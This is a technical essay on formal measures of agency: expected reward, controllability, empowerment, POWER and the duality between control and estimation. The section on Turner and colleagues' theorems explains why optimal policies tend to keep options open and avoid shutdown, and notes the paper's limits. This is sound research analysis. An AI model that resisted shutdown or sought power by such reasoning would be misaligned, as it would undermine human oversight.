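Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this kind of foresight in *Universal Intelligence* with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k earns a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴. Climbing earns nothing, but the agent then slides down in the next cycle, and a slide in cycle k earns 2⁻ᵏ. Resting forever earns 1/16 in total, while climbing at every opportunity earns 1/3. A simple learner that maximizes only its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs. A learner that maximizes the sum of its next two rewards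 climbs.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that defining intelligence as reward maximization overvalues greedy agents. Its example is Stanford's marshmallow experiment, in which children could earn a larger reward by waiting. The objection holds if one scores each decision by its immediate reward. It doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, which uses the total reward over the whole future, because a child who waits has the higher total.

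But willingness to make sacrifices fails in both directions as a test for agency. A ball with enough speed will roll over a small hump into a deeper valley, rising for a while before it ends up lower, without any foresight. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024) found similar detours in every sorting algorithm it tested, where the goal is a fully sorted list. Random movement would produce some detours too, but bubble sort and insertion sort made more as the experimenters froze more items in place, so the paper concludes that they backtrack in response to obstacles. However, bubble sort only compares neighbouring items, so it can do this without looking ahead.

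Whether something counts as a sacrifice depends on which quantity the observer tracks. The controller in the worked example never moves away from its target, so its only sacrifice is effort. Even effort no longer counts as a sacrifice if the observer tracks the cost-to-go instead of the immediate cost, because the best policy reduces the cost-to-go at every step. Similarly, the ball's climb over the hump doesn't count as a sacrifice if the observer tracks its total energy instead of its height.

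Taking the payoff away would be more informative. If the slide stopped giving rewards, an agent that planned with an up-to-date model would stop climbing, but the ball would go over the hump even if there were no valley behind it.

### The share of the gap that a policy closes

Costs-to-go can also provide a score for a policy. Compare its cost with the cost of the passive dynamics and with the lowest possible cost, all from the same starting state and over the same horizon:

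score = (passive cost − policy's cost) / (passive cost − best cost)

Doing nothing scores 0, the best policy scores 1, and a policy that does worse than nothing scores below 0. Multiplying all costs by a positive number or adding a constant to the total costs leaves the score unchanged. But for a fixed problem, the score is just expected utility with a particular zero and unit, as the proof in *Optimisation Measures* would suggest.

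The worked example shows what goes wrong. Here are four policies that start from a state of 10.

| Policy | Total cost | Score over 2 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.1x | 532 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| u = −0.618x | 162 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| u = −x | 200 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.9996 |
| u = −1.9x | 2,426 | −12.7 | −1.35 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

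The last policy overshoots, moving the state from 10 to −9 to 8.1 and so on. Its cost is fifteen times that of the best policy, yet it scores 0.98 over a thousand steps. Without control, the state stays at 10 and adds a cost of 100 at each step, so the passive cost grows without bound. Every policy that eventually brings the state to zero has a finite cost, and the differences between these finite costs become negligible relative to the passive cost. Over an infinite horizon, the score therefore shows only whether a policy stabilizes the system.

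The score is more useful for a system that recovers on its own. If the state halves at each step when left alone, the passive cost from 10 is 133 and the best cost is 113. Removing the whole deviation in one step has a cost of 125 and a score of 0.42, regardless of how long the horizon is.

The baseline matters as much as the horizon. Suppose the baseline is a policy that tosses a coin at each step and moves the state by +10 or −10. Over two steps its expected cost is 500, and the lowest possible cost is 150. Doing nothing has a cost of 200, so it now scores 0.86 instead of 0. The parked car in the discussion of *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* looked like an optimizer for the same reason.

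*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a score of this form to language models on tasks with simulated blocks, with random actions as the baseline. It replaces the best possible policy with the best one available to an agent of the same capabilities, so a model that is bad at stacking blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow. A score above 1 means that the experimenters misjudged those abilities. Unlike a score against the true optimum, this score can distinguish a model that doesn't pursue the goal from one that lacks the ability to reach it, but it requires measuring the model's capabilities separately.

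### Averaging over environments

The cost-to-go is defined for one system with known dynamics. The reviewer of Flint's post considers learning the main thing missing from attractor definitions, and proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. Under this definition, an agent can steer a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. A definition that leaves out learning puts AI in the same category as bacteria and runaway global warming, even though the risks they pose are very different.

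Suppose that, in the worked example, someone may have reversed the controller's wiring, so the dynamics are either x′ = x + u or x′ = x − u. If the wiring is reversed, the policy u = −0.618x makes the state grow by 62% a step, and its cost is infinite. A controller that first makes a tiny movement, measures which way the state moves and then acts accordingly has a cost of about 262 with either wiring. With normal wiring, this is 100 more than the fixed policy's cost, so a score based on that case alone would rank the controller that tests its wiring below the fixed policy.

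Legg and Hutter turn this idea into a measure of intelligence. Their *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that the agent earns in environment μ. It is like a cost-to-go with the sign reversed, but for the agent's own policy π instead of the best one. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The agent has to work out which environment it is in from its observations and rewards.

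Suppose there were only three environments, with lengths of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the other two would score 0.001. A simple learner that earned 0.3 in each of the two shorter environments would score 0.11. This is why Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a basic learning program.

They also had to decide how far ahead an agent should look. A discount factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of only about twenty steps, and any fixed factor makes the horizon too short for some task. They instead require that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1, and let the environment determine when rewards arrive. This keeps every value finite, so the measure avoids the gap score's problem with unbounded costs. However, it doesn't subtract a baseline, so an environment that gives the maximum reward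 whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every agent's score, even if the agent acts at random. This doesn't change the ranking of agents, but it means that a score of zero doesn't represent an absence of intelligence.

The main drawback, which Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is that nobody can compute K exactly. K also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. They argue that the difference between reasonable languages is small, but a difference of only ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. The choice of language could easily decide which of two real controllers scores higher.

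### Expecting success and achieving it

A cost-to-go is an expectation, and it can be wrong. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Players get the note only if they answer "Yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to answer "Yes", but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew. Their measure is meant to reward such choices on average, since worlds with an arbitrary exception in round thirteen take longer to describe and so carry less weight.

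Maximizing expected utility therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome in general, but the convergence results give some conditions under which it does. Suppose a controller minimizes expected total cost without discounting, every state outside the target has a cost above some fixed positive amount, nothing is random, and the controller's model is correct. The controller must then reach the target from any state with a finite cost-to-go, because otherwise its total cost would be infinite. Under these conditions, an expected-utility maximizer is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Giving it more actions can't raise the cost-to-go, so its basin can grow but not shrink.

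The condition about the model is the hardest to drop. The cost-to-go falls along the path the controller predicts, which may not be the path the system takes. In the reversed world, a controller that still uses its original model predicts that 1.618x² will fall by 85% at each step, but the value rises by 162%.

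## Controllability and the range of outcomes an agent can reach

The cost-to-go measures how far a state is from one particular goal, while controllability is the ability to get from any state to any other. Controllability depends on the plant and its actuators, not on the goal or the quality of the controller.

### A cart with one motor

Take a cart on a frictionless track, with position p and velocity v. Once a second, a motor changes the velocity by u:

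p′ = p + v

v′ = v + u

In matrix form this is x′ = Ax + Bu, where A has the rows [1, 1] and [0, 1], and B is the column [0, 1].

Suppose the cart starts at rest at position 0. The first push, u₁, gives it a velocity of u₁ but doesn't move it yet. After the second push, its position is u₁ and its velocity is u₁ + u₂. Two pushes can therefore produce any combination of position and velocity, because the first sets the position and the second corrects the velocity, even though the motor never acts on the position directly.

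Kalman's rank test generalizes this. The last push enters the final state through B, the one before it through AB, the one before that through A²B, and so on. A system with n state variables is controllable exactly when the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B have rank n, meaning they point in n independent directions. Waiting longer than n steps adds no new direction, because Aⁿ is a combination of lower powers of A. For the cart, B is [0, 1] and AB is [1, 1], so the rank is 2. If the motor changed only the position, B and AB would both be [1, 0], so the rank would be 1 and the cart would keep its original velocity.

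Kalman's test shows which directions the actions can influence, but not how far they can move the state, because it assumes that actions can have any size and either sign. The heated room passes the test even though the heater can't cool the room. The system whose state doubles at each step also passes, even when a limit on the action means that some states can't be brought back under control.

### Which directions are cheap

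Let the energy of a sequence of pushes be the sum of their squares. To bring the cart to rest at position 1 in two steps, the motor has to push by +1 and then −1, which takes an energy of 2. To give the cart a velocity of 1 at position 0, the motor stays off for one step and then pushes by +1, which takes an energy of 1.

The *controllability Gramian* contains all such costs in one matrix. For two steps it is

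W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ

which for the cart has the rows [1, 1] and [1, 2]. The least energy that takes the cart from rest at 0 to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x. This is itself a cost-to-go, for a task in which only effort costs anything and the final state is fixed. The inverse, W⁻¹, has the rows [2, −1] and [−1, 1], so the two energies above appear on its diagonal.

| Final position and velocity | Pushes in two steps | Energy | Least energy in three steps |
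|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1, −1 | 1, −2 | 5 | 2.33 |

The rank test classifies every row as reachable. The Gramian also shows that reaching a state ahead and moving forwards takes much less energy than reaching one ahead and moving back. Its eigenvalues are 2.618 and 0.382, so the states reachable with one unit of energy fill an ellipse that extends 1.62 from the centre in the easiest direction and 0.62 in the hardest. If a system is not controllable, the ellipse has zero width in some direction, and no amount of energy moves the system that way. A system is therefore controllable when its Gramian has full rank, and the eigenvalues measure how controllable it is in different directions.

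### What the sensors reveal

*Observability* is the counterpart of controllability for sensors. A system is observable if someone who knows the actions can work out the state from the readings over time. Let the reading be y = Cx. A camera that shows only the cart's position has C = [1, 0], and the system is observable because the difference between two successive readings is the velocity. With only a speedometer, C = [0, 1], and the system is not observable because the readings are the same wherever the cart started.

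A system is observable if and only if the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ have rank n. Here n is 2, and only the camera passes this test, because its rows are [1, 0] and [1, 1], while the speedometer's are [0, 1] twice. The observability Gramian for two readings is CᵀC + (CA)ᵀ(CA). If each camera reading has an independent error with variance 1, the inverse of this Gramian gives the error variances of the best estimate from two readings, which are 1 for the initial position and 2 for the velocity. Transposing the matrices turns the observability test into the controllability test, which is part of Kalman's duality between control and estimation.

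### Empowerment: the capacity of an agent's actions

An agent might move things that it can't perceive, or perceive things that it can't move. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a single measure, *empowerment*, that counts only influence that the agent can also sense. It is the capacity of the channel from actions to later observations:

E(x) = max over p(a) of I(a; s | x)

Here x is the current state, a is a sequence of n actions, s is the sensor reading that follows, and I is mutual information. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) compare empowerment to a combination of controllability and observability. Unlike a rank, empowerment need not be a whole number, and it applies to any system with well-defined probabilities, linear or not.

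The maximum is taken over probability distributions over actions. This matters because many actions may have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent picks uniformly, its actions carry only about 0.08 bits, because it rarely picks the one that differs. Under the best distribution, it picks that action half the time and its actions carry 1 bit, the correct value for two distinct choices.

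In a world without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about. Salge and colleagues reproduce Klyubin's example of a 10 × 10 maze, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor shows its location. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but most end in the same few cells. In five steps, the agent can reach 11 cells from the most confined starting points (3.46 bits of empowerment) and 46 from the best-placed ones (5.52 bits). On an open floor, it could reach 61 (5.93 bits).

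Adding a box to an open floor shows how empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same everywhere. A fixed box blocks the agent's way and lowers empowerment nearby by the same amount whether or not the agent can see it.

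The result can depend on the choice of horizon. In the maze, if the horizon is long enough, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all positions score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which no position is better than any other for an agent with unlimited power.

### Empowerment from the Gramian

The cart's position and velocity are continuous, so without noise its motor could produce infinitely many distinguishable outcomes. Suppose instead that a random error with variance 1 affects each part of the final reading, and that the expected energy of the pushes is at most P. The problem then splits into one independent channel for each eigenvector of the Gramian:

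E = max of Σ ½ log₂(1 + λᵢPᵢ), where the Pᵢ add up to P

The λᵢ are the Gramian's eigenvalues, and Pᵢ is the energy used in direction i. A procedure called water-filling finds the best division of energy. It puts all the energy into the direction with the largest eigenvalue until adding energy to the next direction would bring an equal return, and then it adds energy to both.

For the cart with P = 1, all the energy goes to the direction that is easier to move in, and empowerment is 0.93 bits. The harder direction gets no energy until P exceeds 2.24. With P = 10, the easier direction gets 6.12 and the harder one gets 3.88, and empowerment is 2.70 bits. Adding a third step raises empowerment to 3.79 bits with the same energy. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) interprets empowerment as the largest volume of final states that the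 agent can reach.

The sensor also affects this calculation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a matrix that selects which parts of the state count. With P = 10 and two steps, the cart's empowerment falls from 2.70 bits to 1.73 if only position counts, and to 2.20 if only velocity counts.

*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) shows that capacity can level off as the horizon grows, because the effects of old actions fade in a system that settles on its own. In the heated room, for example, heat supplied ten hours ago has lost 89% of its effect. If the heater's output varies around a steady setting with a total energy of 10, and the thermometer's error has a variance of 1, empowerment is 1.73 bits over one hour and never exceeds 2.42 bits over any horizon.

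A linear system has the same controllability Gramian in every state, so by this measure no position of the cart is better than another. In a nonlinear system, the effect of a small push depends on the system's state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) connects empowerment to the sensitivity of later states to earlier actions, and so to the rates at which neighbouring paths separate. A pendulum with a weak motor can reach more distinct futures from the upright position than from the bottom, because the effect of a slight push grows at the top.

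Some researchers therefore use empowerment as a goal in itself. Salge and colleagues describe a pendulum controller that always takes the action leading to the highest empowerment. Depending on the time step and energy limits, it swings the pendulum up and balances it, lets it hang, or keeps it swinging. Chung and colleagues built a controller that got a simulated one-legged robot up after a fall, with no instruction to stand. The robot settled in a crouch, which was more controllable than standing straight.

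### Influence over things that don't matter

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, including outcomes nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example where this matters. A robot assists a person who has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either hand over a board of seven switches, which blocks all four goals, or freeze the switches, which lets the person reach any of the goals. If given the board, the person can flip at most one switch per step.

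| What the robot allows | Distinguishable histories | Empowerment | Attainable goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 8³ = 512 | 9 bits | None |
| The goals | 13 | 3.70 bits | All four |

The 13 histories are the 12 in which the person chooses one of the four goals at one of three steps, plus the one in which they never choose. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would hand over the switches. Adding switches or steps can widen the gap without limit, but someone with four possible goals can use at most 2 bits to pursue them.

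The ability to attain many goals guarantees a minimum of empowerment, at least when the goals exclude one another, even though no amount of empowerment guarantees that any goal is attainable. If a person could attain any of the four goals, an observer could tell from the outcome which goal the person had. The outcome would then carry information about the goal, which could only have come through the person's actions.

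Measuring how much the outcome reveals about the goal doesn't help either. In another example, a person with two possible goals attains the chosen one 90% of the time, and the outcome reveals 0.9 bits about it. If someone swaps the wires so that pursuing either goal produces the other, the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. Even in 1,000 random environments without useless switches or crossed wires, the state with the most empowerment was the one that revealed the most about the goal only 57.8% of the time.

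*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) describes a similar trap for an agent that maximizes its own empowerment. The agent can either set an irrelevant 8-bit variable or learn the value of a hidden 4-bit variable that it will need for a later task. It chooses the irrelevant variable, and then succeeds at the later task 6.2% of the time, the same rate as guessing blindly among 16 values.

Csaky also distinguishes control of the state from control of the observation. Suppose an agent can put a machine into any of 16 states but sees only which of four lights is on, with each light covering four states. The agent has 4 bits of control over the machine and 2 bits over what it sees. The difference is the 2 bits of information about the state that the lights don't show, which is the largest difference Csaky's theorem allows. An agent can also have more control over the observation than over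 the state. For example, an agent that can change the picture on its own monitor controls what it sees without affecting the machine.

### POWER: the average over many goals

A different approach is to start from goals but not commit to any of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let R be a reward function that assigns a number to each state, D a probability distribution over reward functions, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Then

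POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)], averaged over R drawn from D

V* is the total discounted reward from s under the best policy for R, which is the cost-to-go with its sign reversed. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n states to choose from, its POWER is n/(n + 1). Doubling the number of choices from 100 to 200 adds one bit of empowerment but only about 0.005 to POWER, since the best of 100 random rewards is already close to 1.

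Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because empowerment depends on an arbitrary horizon. For example, suppose someone in a hallway has to enter one of two rooms, each of which leads only back to the hallway. Their empowerment is 1 bit looking one step ahead, zero looking two steps ahead, and 1 bit again looking three steps ahead. POWER instead uses the agent's discount factor, γ, and converges as γ approaches 1. Empowerment can also miss choices along the way, because it normally counts only endpoints. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring influence over the whole history.

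### What the theorems about most goals prove

POWER depends on D. If D contains only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem with a symmetry argument. In a simple example, a path forks. The left branch ends in state A, where the agent must stay. The right branch leads to a junction from which the agent can go to B or C and stay there. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, going left is best in the two cases where A has the highest reward, and going right is best in the other four.

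The general argument pairs each reward function that favours the left branch with one that favours the right, made by swapping the rewards of A and B. So at most half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour the left branch. The theorems extend this to much larger environments, provided that the outcomes of one action include a copy of the outcomes of another, with different states in the same roles. Under these conditions, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, where "most" means at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function.

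The best-known application is to shutdown, a state that the agent can never leave. Shutdown allows only one long-run outcome, while staying active usually allows many. In Pac-Man, a player who maximizes average reward will therefore avoid being caught by a ghost under most reward functions, including ones unlike the game's real score.

The weakest step in the argument is from "most" to "likely". The theorems give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers don't choose among those rearrangements at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it.

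Seeking POWER is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3. With random rewards, the move to the lower POWER is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the other route is a detour for most goals. POWER averages how well the agent could do across goals, so a large advantage for a few goals can outweigh a small disadvantage for many.

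The theory also treats each state of the world as having no internal structure. It can show that one state offers more POWER than another, but not whether the reason is money, fuel or territory. Keeping options open can be harmless. The same results suggest that, for most reward functions, it is optimal not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it can't be undone. Power-seeking is dangerous because of its effect on other people's options, and Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand formally when it reduces those options.

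The theorems concern optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. The paper states that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Lasting and having influence

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, distinguishes a system's persistence, which he calls *agenthood*, from its influence, which he calls *agency*. He tests for persistence using a *viability kernel*, the largest set of safe states in which the system always has the resources for some action that is certain to keep it inside the set. He tests for influence using empowerment, counting only actions that the system has the resources to take.

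A system can lose the ability to avoid breakdown without losing any influence over its next state. Suppose the system whose state doubles at each step, x′ = 2x + u with u between −1 and 1, breaks down permanently if its state goes beyond 16 in either direction. Its viability kernel, the set of states from which it can avoid breakdown indefinitely, runs from −1 to 1. From 0, one action can bring it anywhere between −1 and 1. From 5, one action can bring it anywhere between 9 and 11, which is an equally wide range, but no sequence of actions can prevent breakdown.

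Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that an agent that maximizes empowerment should avoid dying, because after death its actions have no effect and its empowerment is zero. In the example, this holds only if the horizon is long enough. From 5, the system is certain to break down within two steps, so its empowerment over two steps is zero. From 1.1, breakdown is also certain, but the system can last seven steps, so empowerment over a shorter horizon does not reveal the danger. Lasting a long time does not require empowerment, since a stone lasts for millions of years with none.

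Tsiokos also shows how a mistaken model can make a system appear to have influence. In one simulation, a fixed external schedule drives the changes. Treating the schedule as the system's own choice gives 1 bit of empowerment, and treating it as external gives 0. Empowerment therefore can't be used to locate an agent in an unfamiliar system, because someone must first decide which variables are actions.

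### Reach without skill

The three heating policies compared at the start had very different costs, but all three use the same heater in the same room, so empowerment and POWER can't distinguish them. A chess master and a beginner also have the same empowerment if they take over the same position. These quantities measure *reach*, which is what an agent's position, actuators and sensors permit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment, and as a measure of possibility, not of reward.

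Optimization power, by contrast, depends on the outcome a system actually brings about. A skilled system that can reach few outcomes, such as a prisoner with a good plan, may achieve less than a clumsy system that can reach many. A system built for a single purpose can also be very effective with little POWER. For example, a missile about to hit its target has almost no other options left.

Turner and colleagues recognize that ignoring skill can give strange results. By their definition, anyone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of ticket would win. They therefore define a version of POWER that replaces the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually use. Their example has five possible final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent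 that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that has learned to reach the three easy states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. The environment is the same in each case, so the increase comes entirely from skill.

Whether an improvement adds to an agent's reach or its skill depends on what counts as an action. Tsiokos reports that raising a "skill" parameter increased median empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. This parameter changes what the actions do, as a better motor would. Choosing actions better would not raise empowerment, which already assumes the best possible choice. Similarly, learning to throw a stone adds skill but no reach if the actions are individual muscle movements, because a good throw was already among the possible sequences. If "throw" is a single action, practice makes its result more reliable, and empowerment rises.

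## The duality between control and inference

Kalman stated in 1960 that finding the best controller for a linear system is the same mathematical problem as finding the best estimator for one. The link between observability and controllability is one case of this broader principle. Later researchers extended the idea and described action as a kind of inference. If they are right, a definition of agency might need only beliefs, without separate goals.

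### One equation for two problems

In the worked example with dynamics x′ = x + u and a cost of x² + u² per step, if the state can end anywhere, the cost-to-go is x² with one step left, (3/2)x² with two and (8/5)x² with three.

Now suppose that nobody controls the state, and it drifts at random with a variance of 1 per step. An observer who knows the starting point tracks it using readings whose errors also have a variance of 1. Just before the first reading, the variance of the observer's error is 1. The reading halves it and the next drift adds 1, so it is 3/2 before the second reading and 8/5 before the third. Both sequences approach 1.618. In the long run, the controller removes 61.8% of the deviation at each step, and the observer's estimate moves 61.8% of the way from the prediction to each new reading.

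Both sequences come from the *Riccati equation*. If a step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu and the dynamics are x′ = Ax + Bu, the cost-to-go is xᵀPx, and P depends on the matrix P′ for one step fewer:

P = Q + AᵀP′A − AᵀP′B(R + BᵀP′B)⁻¹BᵀP′A

For an observer whose readings are Cx plus noise, the *Kalman filter* gives the best estimate. Over one step, the covariance of its error goes from Σ to

Σ′ = N + AΣAᵀ − AΣCᵀ(M + CΣCᵀ)⁻¹CΣAᵀ

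where N is the covariance of the random disturbances and M that of the sensor errors. Doya (2021), in *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control*, lists the substitutions that turn one equation into the other:

| Control | Estimation |
|---|---|
| Cost-to-go matrix P | Error covariance Σ |
| Dynamics A | Transposed dynamics Aᵀ |
| Actuators B | Sensors C = Bᵀ |
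| Cost of deviations Q | Covariance of disturbances N |
| Cost of actions R | Covariance of sensor errors M |
| Backwards from the end | Forwards from the start |

Steering the cart with a motor that changes only its velocity is the dual of estimating its state with a camera that measures only its position.

Kim and Mehta (2024), in *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control*, set out the reason for the match, which is that choosing how much weight to give each reading is itself a control problem. Suppose the observer has readings from after the first and second drifts and wants to predict the position after the third. Let the weights on the two readings be k₁ and k₂, with the rest of the weight on the known starting point. The third drift enters the error in full. A share of 1 − k₂ of the second drift remains uncorrected, as does a share of 1 − k₂ − k₁ of the first. Adding the sensor errors,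 the variance is

1 + (1 − k₂)² + (1 − k₂ − k₁)² + k₂² + k₁²

This is also the cost for a controller that starts at 1, moves by −k₂ and then moves by −k₁. The minimum is 8/5, at k₂ = 0.6 and k₁ = 0.2. The controller's first action corresponds to the observer's latest reading, so time runs in opposite directions in the two problems.

### Costs as logarithms of probabilities

Kalman's duality holds for linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Todorov (2008), in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, calls it an artifact of that setting. One of his two reasons is that the duality relies on matrix transposes, and Aᵀ has no equivalent when a general function a(x) replaces the matrix A.

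The other reason is that the table pairs the wrong quantities. Outside the linear case, the natural way to link costs and probabilities is to treat a cost as minus the logarithm of a probability. For a Gaussian belief with variance Σ, minus the log of the density is x²/(2Σ) plus a constant, so a sharply curved cost corresponds to a small variance. The cost-to-go matrix should therefore match the inverse of the covariance, but Kalman's table matches it to the covariance itself.

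Todorov replaces the Kalman filter with the information filter, which tracks the inverse covariance. The cost of deviations now corresponds to the precision of the sensors, and the actions correspond to the random disturbances. The transpose disappears, and the time reversals cancel.

The two versions give the same numbers when every weight is 1, but not otherwise. If the weight on u² is 12, the cost-to-go is 4x². In Kalman's version, this large weight corresponds to a poor sensor with an error variance of 12, and the observer's error variance settles at 4. In Todorov's, it corresponds to a state that drifts little, with a variance of 1/12 per step, and the present and future readings give an estimate of the present state with an error variance of 1/4.

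The connection is easier to picture in a version for systems without noise. Suppose an observer knows that the state started at 10, and every later sensor reading is zero. Staying near 10 would require very large sensor errors, while dropping to zero at once would require very large drift. With all variances equal to 1, the most probable path is 10, 3.82, 1.46, 0.56 and so on, the same path that the optimal controller produces.

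### Choosing probabilities instead of actions

To extend the duality to random systems with any dynamics, Todorov changes what a controller chooses. Let p(x′|x) be the passive dynamics. The controller replaces them with transition probabilities u(x′|x) of its own, but it cannot make an impossible transition possible. A step costs

ℓ(x, u) = q(x) + KL(u‖p)

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x and the KL divergence is the price of departing from the passive dynamics. Researchers call problems of this kind *KL control*. The Bellman equation becomes

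v(x) = q(x) + min over u of Σ u(x′|x) { log [u(x′|x)/p(x′|x)] + v(x′) }

Now let z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the cost-to-go is small. Since v(x′) = −log z(x′), the expression in braces is log [u/(pz)]. The products p(x′|x)z(x′) don't add up to 1, so call their sum G(x) and divide by it. This gives

v(x) = q(x) − log G(x) + min over u of KL(u‖pz/G)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore u = pz/G, which needs no search over actions. The last term vanishes, and taking exponentials leaves

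z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

The equation no longer contains a minimum, and each value of z is a weighted sum of others, so ordinary linear algebra can solve it. Todorov used this approach to find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times as fast as with dynamic programming.

His simplest example is a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive dynamics are a fair toss. The controller can bias the coin at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the fair toss, in nats.

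| Chance of heads | Expected cost of heads | Cost of biasing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the formula, z is 0.368 for heads and 1 for tails, so the optimal probability of heads is 0.368/1.368, or about 0.27. Ruling out heads altogether has a higher cost than leaving the coin alone.

The same numbers appear in an inference problem. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a lamp then lights. The lamp always lights after tails, but only 36.8% of the time after heads. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the coin landed heads is again 0.27. The overall probability of the lamp lighting was 0.684, and the negative natural logarithm of 0.684 is 0.38, the lowest total in the table.

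With many steps, imagine that a lamp lights in each state x with probability exp(−q(x)) while the system follows its passive dynamics. Let r(x) be the probability that the lamp lights now and at every later step, given that the system is in x. The lamp has to light now, and then keep lighting from whichever state comes next, so

r(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) r(x′)

This is the equation for z. The exponential of minus the cost-to-go is therefore proportional to the probability of the future observations given the present state.

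It follows that steering and selection can be indistinguishable. If we run many unsteered copies of the system and discard every copy whose lamp ever fails to light, the remaining copies follow the same paths, with the same probabilities, as a system under optimal control. Demski's distinction between selection and control describes a real difference in how the result comes about, but in this class of problems nobody could tell from the paths alone which process produced them.

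KL control also evaluates positions differently from ordinary control. Suppose two junctions are both two steps from an exit, each step costs 1, and the passive dynamics choose either branch of a junction with equal probability. Both branches of the first junction lead out, but one branch of the second leads to a pit with no way out. The first junction has a cost-to-go of 2, and the second has 2.69, because avoiding the pit adds 0.69 nats, or one bit (a unit that makes such costs comparable with optimization power). Todorov describes this as a built-in preference for error tolerance.

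*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gomez and Opper, 2009) treats control as a single choice of distribution over whole paths. One of its examples has eight blocks in two piles of four, on opposite sides of a ring with four places. Making one pile takes eight moves. If the penalty for not stacking the blocks is high, the best policy picks at random among four equally good first moves. Choosing any one of them for certain would be worse because it would depart further from the passive dynamics. An ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. If the penalty is a fifth as high, the best policy is to leave the blocks where they are, so someone who judged agency by visible effort would not recognize the optimization.

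### Success as an observation

In most problems, an agent chooses only its actions, and the world determines the transition probabilities for each action. Sergey Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) shows how to treat such problems as inference, an approach known as *control as inference*.

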